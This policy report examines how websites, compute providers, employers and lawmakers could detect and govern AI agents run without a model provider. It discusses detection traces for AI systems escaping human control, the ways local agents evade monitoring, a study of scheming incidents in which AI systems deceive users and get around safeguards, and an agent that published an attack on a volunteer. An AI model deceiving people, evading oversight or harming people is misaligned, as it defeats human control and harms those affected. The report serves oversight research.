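Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for verification:

- **Honest identification.** The bot must identify itself in a way that Cloudflare can check, such as a Web Bot Auth signature or a published list of network addresses.
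- **Good behaviour.** The bot must follow each site's instructions for automated visitors and keep its request rate reasonable. Cloudflare must not have seen it attack sites or evade their owners' preferences.

The operator applies through an online form. Cloudflare can later withdraw the status, for example if the bot's traffic doesn't match its stated purpose or the operator leaves security flaws unpatched.

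Neither condition depends on which model an agent uses or where it runs. Cloudflare also has a label, "Direct", for bots with a single operator who usually runs them on their own infrastructure, and a home agent fits that description. The current rules are more open than Cloudflare's earlier category of "signed agents", which it has since merged into the verified group. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defined that category as requiring the platform hosting the agent to sign its requests, and a fully local agent has no such platform.

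The process still suits companies better than individuals. A personal agent may shop for shoes and then check a bus timetable, so its operator would struggle to state a purpose that stays accurate. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, written before the July rules, criticized the process for requiring a minimum volume of traffic and removing bots from the listing when they became inactive. Cloudflare's current conditions include no minimum, but reviewing applications from millions of home operators would be hard.

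Websites can also turn away a verified agent for reasons unrelated to safety. In July Cloudflare announced that, from 15 September, domains new to its service would block agents by default on pages with advertisements. Lee and Becker explain that an advertisement signals that the owner wants a person to see the page. The owner can change the setting, but the default protects advertising income. Services will enforce rules that serve their own interests, which overlap only partly with the public's interest in safe agents.

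Cloudflare has since turned to agents that many people share. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that a website receiving requests from such an agent sees the company running it but not the customer who gave the instruction. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that websites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one abusive account behind a shared agent, instead of having to tolerate the abuse or block everyone who uses the service.

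This improvement requires a company between the operator and the website. A fully local agent reaches the website through the operator's own connection. The website can block that connection or the operator's account, but it has no company to complain to if the agent comes back under another name.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, has the opposite problem because it is meant to admit software and keep people out. When Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, owners had to claim their agents with a post on X. Claimed agents could post, comment and vote, while people could only read.

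The owner's post showed only that someone with an X account vouched for the agent, not that software wrote its messages. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, got in and posted by hand, using the same commands as the agents.

The rule did little to limit how many agents one person could register. In February, the security company Wiz found an exposed key to Moltbook's database, which listed 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 owners, or about 88 per owner. The key also gave access to the agents' login tokens. A few days earlier, 404 Media had reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Until Moltbook fixed this, even an honestly claimed account was poor evidence of who was posting.

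Later that month, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle about lobsters before posting. The puzzle was written in garbled text that a language model can decipher much faster than a person. Critics pointed out that a person could give the puzzle to a model. Passing the test shows that the poster has access to a language model, but not that the model decided what to post.

Meta bought Moltbook in March. By June the site claimed almost 2.9 million registered agents and described about 207,000 of them (7%) as "human-verified".

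A bank would check its customers more carefully than a new social network does. But even a stricter test that a person is present when an account is opened wouldn't establish who or what will use the account the next day.

### When an agent uses a site as a person would

Many services offer an API, an interface designed for software, and can set conditions on its use. An agent can often avoid those conditions by opening the ordinary web pages instead. Chan and colleagues identified this weakness in 2024 but expected many operators to prefer APIs anyway, because they are easier for software to use. Ease of use is a good reason to expect cooperation from an operator who wants a reliable shopping assistant, but not from one who wants to commit fraud.

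Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are easy for people but hard for software. These puzzles work only as long as people solve them better than models do. Chan and colleagues therefore wanted tests that would still work as agents improved.

Cloudflare now looks at how visitors behave over time. Its Precursor tool follows a visitor's whole session instead of relying on a single test, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. A session gives Cloudflare much more evidence than one click on a box, but people don't all behave alike. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives several examples of people who don't fit the usual pattern:

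- a chief executive whose browser summarises the news;
- someone who automates a concert booking because tickets go on sale at night;
- a visually impaired person who uses a screen reader;
- employees whose company sends all their traffic through a security service.

A website that blocks everything unusual will block some of these people. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that sites can also mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies their content in bulk.

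Cloudflare attributes about 57% of all web requests to bots. This figure doesn't show how well websites recognise agents, because it includes all kinds of automated traffic, such as search engine crawlers, and leaves out any agent that Cloudflare mistook for a person.

To judge a detector, a website needs to know what share of agents it misses, what share of people it wrongly flags, and what share of the site's visitors are agents. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors, of whom 2,000 are agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It flags 1,800 agents and 980 people, so more than a third of the flagged visitors are human. If half of the visitors were agents, the same detector would flag 45,000 agents and only 500 people.

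The harm from these mistakes depends on what the shop does with flagged visitors. Asking them to confirm their order delays 980 people by a few seconds, while refusing them loses the shop up to 980 customers. An imperfect detector is therefore better suited to triggering an extra check than a ban.

A detector's error rates can also be misleading if it was tested only on agents whose operators weren't trying to hide them. The operator of a fully local agent controls all its software and can change how it behaves, so a detector is likely to do worst against the operators a website most wants to stop.

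Services can avoid part of the problem by checking the action instead of the visitor. A bank can confirm every large transfer with the account holder, whether a person or an agent requested it, as long as the confirmation goes to a device the agent can't use. Matplotlib's volunteers couldn't find out who ran MJ Rathbun, but they could still reject its code. This protects the service and its customers, but it does less for outsiders, such as the target of a hostile article that an agent publishes on its own blog.

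### Limiting agents without identifying them

Websites could also limit what each visitor does without learning who the visitor is. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposed this for agents. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* explains that an organisation would give a user a credential, which the user could present to a website a limited number of times. Neither the website nor the issuer could track its use. The credential could also hide which organisation issued it and prove only that the issuer belonged to a trusted group.

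Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has started designing such a system with Cloudflare and other browser makers. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* describes PACT, a planned protocol meant to separate authorised agents from abusive bots without shutting out automation.

This could suit fully local agents well because the credential would not have to come from a model provider. In Mozilla's plan, any website could vouch for a visitor, so an operator might rely on a long-standing account at a forum or shop. The limit on uses would make it harder for an operator to flood a site with requests, even if the agent looked exactly like a person.

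But somebody has to choose the trusted group. If websites accept credentials only from a few large companies, those companies will decide who gets in. Mozilla wants to avoid leaving control with "a small number of gatekeepers", and admits that building the system for the open web will be challenging. The privacy of such credentials would also prevent the victim of a harmful agent from using them to trace the agent's operator.

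### Who gets shut out

Checks by services could strengthen the largest providers if independent operators have to switch to a certified provider before banks and shops will deal with them. Chan and colleagues warned that those providers might keep excessive records or serve some users badly, such as someone who needs an agent that works in a language with little training data. With heavy reliance on a few providers, one company's failure could also affect many people at once.

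The checks would then restore governance through providers by making it inconvenient to run an agent without one. Some regulators might welcome that, but people who run agents locally to protect confidential files would have to choose between their privacy and access to ordinary services.

Lee and Becker acknowledge the risk in Cloudflare's own plans, writing that trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable" and that small sources of traffic need privacy. They also call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". Losing that status is one of the few penalties that could affect a fully local agent on many websites at once, but a private company would decide when to impose it. Agent Community describes the verification programme as quality control for Cloudflare's customers and "gatekeeping in the broader web context".

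Large companies can also negotiate with services like Cloudflare, while someone running one agent at home has no comparable influence. In July Cloudflare planned to apply the stricter of a website's two rules to any crawler that gathers pages for both search and AI training. Sites that blocked training would therefore have blocked the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft. On 15 September, the day the change was due, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation and a shared model with those three companies, which would let sites stay in search results while refusing AI training.

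There is a principled case for letting people choose their own agents. The W3C TAG, a group that advises on the design of the web, defines a "user agent" as software that interacts with websites on a user's behalf. Browsers are the usual example, but the definition can also cover AI systems that help people use websites. On this view, a shop that refuses a customer's agent because of who made it is acting much like one that refuses a customer's browser.

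The comparison is weaker when an agent makes far more requests than a person would. According to Rijo, Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents create and argues that websites bear the cost of nearly all of them. A site can reduce that cost by charging heavy users or slowing them down, without asking who built the agent.

Besides free identifiers, Chan and colleagues suggest that courts could limit exclusion by considering an operator's safeguards when deciding liability, so that services wouldn't have to turn away everyone who lacks them.

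### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a law that would stop large platforms from shutting out independent agents that are on a government register. The discussion draft dates from June (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

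The draft would let users appoint an agent to handle their purchases, posts and account settings on any platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The platform would have to provide an interface for these agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms. If it gave its own agent access, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent interface.

*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who could use an independent agent instead of Amazon's Alexa. Goodman traces the idea partly to the Carterfone decision of 1968, which made American telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. Warner's office makes a similar case for competition in its summary, *AI AGENT Act*, promising that start-ups will "compete on equal terms" with the biggest technology companies.

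In return, an agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection regulator. The agent would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's directions, keep records of its actions and act with the care of a prudent person. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if its agents broke these rules.

Platforms could refuse agents whose providers hadn't registered, agents that repeatedly facilitated fraud, and agents whose users had withdrawn consent. They could also set security standards and charge for heavy use. Warner's office explains in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) that registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as the app that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used to collect people's Facebook data. The office's example of heavy use is an agent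 that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

### Could a self-built agent qualify?

It probably could under the June draft. The definition of a provider includes a user who operates an agent "on the user's own behalf", and the draft does not require a hosted model or a company. Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill that Warner introduced in July is based on the assumption that consumers will get their agents from third parties. Most of the provisions read that way, but the definition in the draft clearly covers people who run their own.

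The draft is less clear in one clause, which gives users a right to appoint agents "offered by" a registered provider. Someone who builds an agent for personal use doesn't offer it to anyone. Other clauses refer to agents that a provider "operates or offers", so the narrower wording looks like careless drafting rather than a decision to exclude home operators. Congress could fix the clause by adding a word.

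The operator would still have to meet several requirements:

- **Limited authority.** The agent must act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". An agent that logs in with its owner's full password would probably not qualify until the owner gave it narrower permissions.
- **Registration.** The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they comply. It or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration.
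- **Duties to the user.** The operator would need reasonable measures to make sure that the agent met the duties of care, loyalty and record-keeping.
- **The platform's security standards.** A platform could turn the agent away for failing them. It would have to give its reasons and report the refusal to the FTC, and the operator would get time to fix the problem (14 days in the draft) and could appeal.

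Registration may be the hardest part to run on a large scale. OpenClaw has spread so fast that, even if only a small fraction of operators registered, the FTC could not examine each agent closely without leaving operators waiting for months. If it approved agents almost automatically instead, platforms would learn little about whether an agent was safe.

A fully local agent could meet some of the duties more easily than a hosted one. It can keep the user's data on their own machine, and OpenClaw already saves a transcript of what an agent does. The duty of care is harder to meet, because a model may misread an instruction or obey a hostile email. The draft also forbids users to waive these duties. Someone who is both operator and user would owe duties to themselves and could not agree to take more risk.

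The security standards could exclude home agents even if the definition includes them. If a platform required proof that an agent ran unmodified software, most home computers could not provide it. The draft allows only standards that are reasonably necessary to address a threat, so an operator could challenge such a rule. But an individual is less likely than a company to have the time and money for an appeal.

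Goodman doubts that the technology is ready for any agent, hosted or local, finding that the reliable records the bill depends on, of what an agent did and why, don't yet exist. Goodman also questions whether the FTC is independent enough to run the register. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. An FTC under political pressure could misuse a list of people who run their own agents, or remove an operator's right of access to every large platform at once.

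That power would also be the closest substitute for a provider's ability to suspend an account, but it would not stop the agent from running and would apply only to the special interface that platforms built for registered agents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls its user's browser and visits a platform as the user. An operator who never registered, or whom the FTC had removed from the register, could still try to use the ordinary website, and the platform would again have to work out whether the visitor was a person.

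## Can compute companies or outside observers detect these agents?

Website operators can detect an agent only when it visits their site. Otherwise, an observer has to detect the computer it runs on or the traffic between the agent and its model. A small model can run on a home computer, where outsiders can see little, but the largest models need hardware that most people have to rent.

### How much memory a model needs

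A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, usually the memory attached to a graphics chip. Each weight, or parameter, takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish models with 16 bits per parameter, but operators can round each parameter to 4 bits, usually with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes (GB), and one with a trillion needs 500 GB. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 GB at exactly 4 bits, but its files take up 1,560 GB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter.

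A model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Agents use a lot of it because the framework sends instructions, notes and fetched pages along with each request. The amount per token depends on the model's design. At 100 kilobytes per token, a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes 10 GB. A 30-billion-parameter model would then need 25 GB, which is slightly too much for a 24 GB graphics card but fits on NVIDIA's 32 GB RTX 5090.

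| Parameters | Weights | Hardware sold in 2026 that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A gaming card with 24 or 32 GB |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | A desktop machine such as NVIDIA's DGX Spark, with 128 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Four of NVIDIA's H200 data-centre chips, with 564 GB between them |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,560 GB | Twelve H200 chips, with 1,692 GB |

The first two rows describe agents that people can run at home, and the last two describe agents that mostly need rented machines. A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues gave similar figures, saying that systems near the frontier need at least eight to sixteen graphics chips and that some designs need 72 or more.

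The sources disagree about whether AI is moving towards rented or home hardware. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees said that the price of ordinary computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, and expected this to push advanced AI towards the cloud. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that developers can now compress abilities that once needed a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware. Both could be right, because the best models may stay in data centres while models that run on home hardware keep improving. An agent that writes fraudulent letters doesn't need the best model.

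### Running many agents

Several agents can share one copy of a model's weights, but each agent running at the same time needs its own working memory. With the figures above, ten agents would need 115 GB (15 GB for the weights and 10 GB for each agent), which would just fit on a DGX Spark. A hundred would need 1,015 GB, which would fit on a server with eight H200 chips.

An operator who isn't in a hurry can run the same number of agents on less hardware by having them take turns. Agents spend much of their time waiting for web pages to load or programs to finish, so taking turns may not slow them down much. Nobody can therefore work out the number of agents from the hardware alone.

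The speed of the hardware also limits how much the agents can do. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could generate more than 5 million tokens a day, or about 58 per second nonstop. A gaming card can run some small models that fast. A hundred such agents would need far more hardware, and their operator would have a good reason to rent it.

### Asking large customers for proof

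In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggested that compute providers could help oversee large deployments that have no model provider. Someone who runs a vast number of agents can have a large effect on the world, and also uses enough computing power to be noticeable. If a compute provider could identify such a customer and tell that they were running agents, it could ask for proof of oversight measures, such as agent identifiers, monitoring or logs. Chan and colleagues expected many large operators to rent computing power, since compute providers can run hardware more cheaply than customers can.

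They did not work out what would count as proof. A customer could show the compute provider a log that left out the worst behaviour. Hardware attestation would be better evidence that a monitoring program was running, and it is more practical on rented machines than on home computers.

A compute provider can also stop an agent by switching off the machine it runs on. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the ways providers could enforce rules, with the example of an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. However, the operator of an ordinary agent on a rented machine could keep a copy of its files and restart it elsewhere.

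### What a compute provider can know

Compute providers already have some of the information they would need to detect these agents, because they know who pays the bill and which hardware the customer ordered. Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider could use this information to pick out customers who need checking without looking at their code or data.

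Heim and colleagues add that basic technical data on hardware use would probably let a provider tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and estimate how much computation the customer has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not learn details such as what the training data contained or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

This is enough to find a company training a frontier model, which is what Heim and colleagues mainly had in mind. It is much less useful for finding agents, because the same rented chips could be running a chatbot, a translation service or a thousand agents. Traffic to many different websites might be a clue if the whole agent ran on the rented machine, but an operator can run the framework on their own computer and rent hardware only for the model. The compute provider would then see encrypted requests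 coming from that computer and encrypted answers going back.

The provider could ask customers what they are doing, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that the answers would be hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope that customers could eventually use the same technology to prove facts about their work without revealing anything else, though this needs more research.

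The scale also differs. Heim and colleagues wanted to confine the burden to customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a person would spend renting twelve chips to run Kimi K3. A determined operator could also split the work among several compute providers, or break into someone else's cloud account, where the bill would be in the victim's name.

Ansari sees a similar difficulty with extending customer checks from training to everyday use. Training involves a few large customers who commit to long jobs, while a model in use receives a huge number of small requests, many of them from other programs. Ansari rated 20 methods of overseeing models in use and found that major companies already had the basic technology for 15 of them. But Ansari's ratings are based on the assumption that the company serving the model cooperates and that the user has limited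 skills. Ansari treats locally run models as a gap in coverage.

### Current customer checks

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the Commerce Department to make American compute providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The newest American requirements come from export controls and are aimed mainly at China.

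For years, the US government did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Commerce Department took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in another country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Data centres have to investigate their customers, including who owns them. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already serve these companies have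 90 days to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The threshold is far too high to catch most agents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre would have to supply these companies with the equivalent of about 760 H200s to reach it. The twelve chips that can hold Kimi K3 come to 1.6% of the threshold. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so an American company could run thousands of agents without triggering it.

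Two other measures have a similar focus:

- **Chip sales to China.** A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows some chip exports to China on several conditions. One is that the recipient checks its own customers rigorously, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
- **The Cloud Security Act.** This bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

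None of these measures would require a compute provider to find out whether a customer is running agents. Ansari found the same gap in the EU AI Act and the revoked American order, whose thresholds count the computing power used to train a model but not the power used to run it.

### Twelve traces

People without access to a compute provider's records can look for other signs. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source investigation, and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rated each trace on how feasible it would be to monitor and how valuable it would be for detection. The ratings below are theirs, but the last column is an inference from how a fully local agent works.

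| Trace | Feasibility | Value | With a fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of bad behaviour that users share | High | High | Only if the operator shares them |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High | Remains where outsiders see the work |
| Traffic to companies that run models | Medium | High | Disappears |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium | High | Mostly visible to the operator |
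| Unexpected connections, or copies on other machines | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High | Remains if the agent spreads |
| Purchasing records, budgets and official filings | High | Medium | Remains for institutions, not individuals |
| Activity and leaks in public code repositories | High | Medium | Remains if the agent works on public code |
| Reports to AI incident databases | High | Medium | Remains if someone notices and reports it |
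| The security record of the agent's vendor | Medium | Medium | Usually no vendor to check |
| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium | Remains if the agent sets any up |
| Odd patterns in how decisions are made | Medium | Medium | Mostly visible to the operator |
| Activity at an inhuman pace or without breaks | Medium | Low | Remains on public accounts |

Bollinger and colleagues were looking for systems that escape human control or drift from their instructions. A local agent that faithfully carries out a fraudster's orders does neither. Some of the traces might still reveal such an agent, but the list was not designed for that.

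### Traffic to model providers

The researchers think these agents can be detected most reliably through their traffic to companies that run models. The strongest models need so much hardware that only a few companies serve them, and an agent that uses one of these models has to contact the company serving it at every step of its reasoning. To do this, the agent's computer must look up the company's internet address and connect to it. The connection is encrypted, but someone watching the network can see where it goes and how often.

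The cybersecurity director called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". That is one expert's judgement, and nobody has published how many agents the method would find or how many people it would wrongly flag. Many programmers send the same kind of traffic, so Bollinger and colleagues accept that an agent would stand out only if its traffic were unusually heavy or came at strange times.

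A person's internet company or employer can see which addresses their computer contacts, and so can the model provider. A member of the public can't, although the researchers write that outsiders could monitor this traffic without privileged access. A victim such as Hugging Face can't see it either, because the requests to the model travel between other computers.

A fully local agent produces no such traffic to watch, because its prompts never leave the computer. The operator probably downloaded the weights from a public website, but so did many other people. The computer uses more electricity while running the model, much as it would during a demanding game.

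The agent's other traffic looks ordinary too. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that a local agent leaves the same traces as a person using that machine, because it has the same hardware, browser and internet connection. The engineer thought looking for technical differences would be "futile" and recommended judging agents by what they do. Another interviewee had spent years trying to automatically flag abnormal behaviour on servers and browsers, and said "we never really succeeded at that." Lists of known threats compiled by people had worked better, according to this interviewee.

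### Traces of a fully local agent

Bollinger and colleagues say a fully local agent leaves "close to zero" outside traces, apart from what it does in public. For example, an agent that contributes to open-source software leaves a record of its changes, and may leak a password or introduce a recognisable flaw. This evidence may be becoming rarer. A security engineer told the researchers that programmers increasingly keep AI-modified code to themselves because they don't trust it enough to put their names on it.

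People who were harmed by an agent, or just dealt with one, can also report it. Several organisations run public databases of AI incidents, and a report may be the only outside record of what a local agent did. But someone has to realise that an agent was involved and decide to report it, and no government or company has promised to investigate.

Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. They found 698 credible incidents of "scheming", such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards. One of them matches the MJ Rathbun case. This method can find local agents as well as hosted ones, but only when somebody publishes what happened.

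Bollinger and colleagues also propose a database to which operators could voluntarily send their agents' logs. This could help researchers learn what normal local agents look like, though Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious operator would not contribute.

Nobody has tested the framework on a confirmed loss of control, and its authors knew of no confirmed case when the study appeared in June 2026. Researchers can now study a real incident, the attack on Hugging Face the following month. But OpenAI was running the models, so the attack can't show whether anyone could detect an agent on a home computer.

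### What an employer can see

An employer can inspect the computers it owns, so it has a much better chance of finding a local agent. Many companies aren't yet looking in the right place, according to *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot* (Underhill, 2026), an article based on the views of Josh McCarthy, chief product officer of the security company Arms Cyber.

McCarthy explains that companies mostly watch their networks and their employees' use of cloud services. An employee who runs a model with a program such as Ollama or LM Studio can have it read confidential files without sending anything over the network or logging in to a service. Security software on the computer may not flag this, because it looks for malicious programs, and Ollama and LM Studio are legitimate.

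McCarthy recommends monitoring the computer itself to see which AI programs are running, which files they open and what they do. Arms Cyber, a security company, may profit from this advice, but the technical point is sound. Bollinger and colleagues describe tools that record file access and new processes in the core of the operating system, where an agent would have difficulty altering the record.

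Simpler measures would also catch many agents. An employer can search its computers for OpenClaw and Ollama, stop employees from installing software without permission, and look for very large downloads from sites that distribute weights. These measures are suited to careless or curious employees, but someone who wants to hide an agent can run it on a personal laptop. The employer would then have to rely on controlling which files and accounts that laptop can reach.

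### The risk of surveillance

Chan and colleagues warn that a compute provider that monitors its customers might infer sensitive information from their deployments, and that attackers could steal this information if the provider's security was poor. They also think that because a few companies dominate the market, monitoring those companies' customers would amount to monitoring much of society. A government could misuse this monitoring to follow people's private affairs.

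Heim and colleagues propose using only information that providers mostly have already, and concentrating on the largest customers. This is a reasonable compromise for frontier training, but it works less well for agents, because a provider can't tell from bills and hardware data whether a customer is running any. To find out, the provider would have to examine the prompts or the agents' connections, which could include medical questions, private letters and business secrets. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

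Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the harm. Providers could release totals instead of individual records. Authorities could be required to show a compelling need, or get approval from an independent body, before seeing a named person's data. Providers could also publish what they collect and how often governments ask for it. Independent custodians could hold the logs so that neither the provider nor the government controlled them.

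Monitoring at work raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A program that records every file an agent opens will probably also record the files an employee opens, and OpenClaw acts through its user's own accounts. An employer can reduce the intrusion by recording only the activity of known AI programs, but would then miss any it didn't recognise.

Monitoring compute providers' customers is easiest to justify for very large deployments, because few people run them and they could do the most damage. Lowering the size threshold far enough to find single agents would put students, researchers and small businesses under observation. It would still miss every agent on a home computer, and operators could avoid it by buying a graphics card and using a smaller model.

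## What duties does the law place on whoever runs the agent?

An operator has legal duties even if nobody else can see the agent at work. Those duties depend heavily on what the operator uses the agent for. Consider three operators in the European Union, which has the most detailed rules:

- A hobbyist runs OpenClaw with a downloaded Qwen model to answer private mail.
- A recruiting firm with 20 employees uses the same software to screen job applicants.
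- An agent company retrains an open-weight model and sells it to small businesses as an office assistant.

### Roles and dates in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even for free. A provider need not run the model for anyone. A deployer only uses the system.

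Most of the demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed those duties in July 2026 and added two bans.

| Rules | Apply from | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 (2 December 2026 for two new bans on sexual imagery) | Providers and deployers of any system |
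| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | The developer of the open-weight model |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-made content | 2 August 2026 (marking from 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) | The agent company |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | The recruiting firm |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | None of the three |

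### The hobbyist

The hobbyist has no duties as a deployer, because Article 2(10) excludes people who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*).

That exclusion doesn't cover a provider's duties, and someone who joins a framework to a model has arguably developed an AI system. The definition of "putting into service" in Article 3 includes supplying a system "for own use", so on a literal reading the hobbyist could be a provider. Answering private mail isn't a high-risk use, so this would have little effect beyond Article 50, which requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The hobbyist might then have to notify everyone the agent writes to. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, since the definition of a provider refers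 to a "name or trademark", which fits a business better than a person at home.

The personal exclusion may also stop applying when an agent acts in public. EU data protection law has a similar exemption, and in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that it did not cover a woman who had published information about her colleagues on an open website. By that reasoning, the operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on a software volunteer, might count as a deployer.

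Even so, the Act would have done little for the volunteer. Outside high-risk uses, deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI and label deepfakes and some published text, but they have few other duties. The volunteer would have to rely on national defamation law or on data protection law.

### The firm that screens applicants

The recruiting firm will have much heavier duties from December 2027. As a deployer, it will have to follow the system's instructions for use, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor how the system works and suspend it if a risk appears, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). It will also have to tell applicants that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. Before using the agent on its own staff, it will have to inform them and their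 representatives.

A firm that builds its own screening agent from OpenClaw and Qwen has no seller to get the instructions from, unlike a firm that buys a recruitment product. It would probably be the provider as well as the deployer, because it has developed a system for its own use. Even if someone else had supplied a complete general-purpose agent, the firm could become the provider under Article 25(1)(c) by giving that agent a high-risk purpose (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*).

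A provider's duties include writing technical documentation, checking that the system meets the Act's requirements, signing a declaration, attaching the CE safety mark and registering the system. The firm could do the checking itself, because among the listed high-risk uses only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. It would still have to show that the agent was suitably accurate. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this requirement suits tasks with a right answer, such as recognising images, but that many of an agent's tasks have none. Reasonable recruiters can disagree, for example, about who should get an interview.

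The firm couldn't count on much help from the developers of the agent's components. Article 25(4) requires suppliers to agree in writing to give a high-risk provider the information it needs, but exempts free, open-source tools such as OpenClaw. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, even free ones, so Alibaba might owe the firm a written agreement about Qwen, although it is hard to see how a developer could sign one with every business that downloads its weights. The July amendments added fines for breaking Article 25(4).

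Fines for breaching most provider and deployer duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies the lower figure is the limit, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

The firm could delay the high-risk duties by putting the agent into service before 2 December 2027, because the rules apply to systems already in service on that date only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing the model with a much better one might count as such a change, but CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that officials were still writing guidelines on substantial modifications. Discrimination and data protection law already apply to the firm's decisions.

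### The company that sells an agent

The agent company is clearly a provider because it sells a system under its own name. It must design the agent to disclose that it is AI. Article 50 places that duty on the provider alone, so a customer who deletes the notice from the agent's instructions may not break the Act.

The company may also be selling a high-risk system without meaning to. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service won't be enough if the company's other materials suggest that customers could use the agent for hiring. A company that genuinely and clearly excludes high-risk uses also doesn't have to help a customer who ignores the exclusion.

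A provider has fewer duties when the agent runs on the customer's own machine. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the provider of a high-risk system must keep the system's automatic logs only "when under their control", and the customer usually controls the logs of a local agent.

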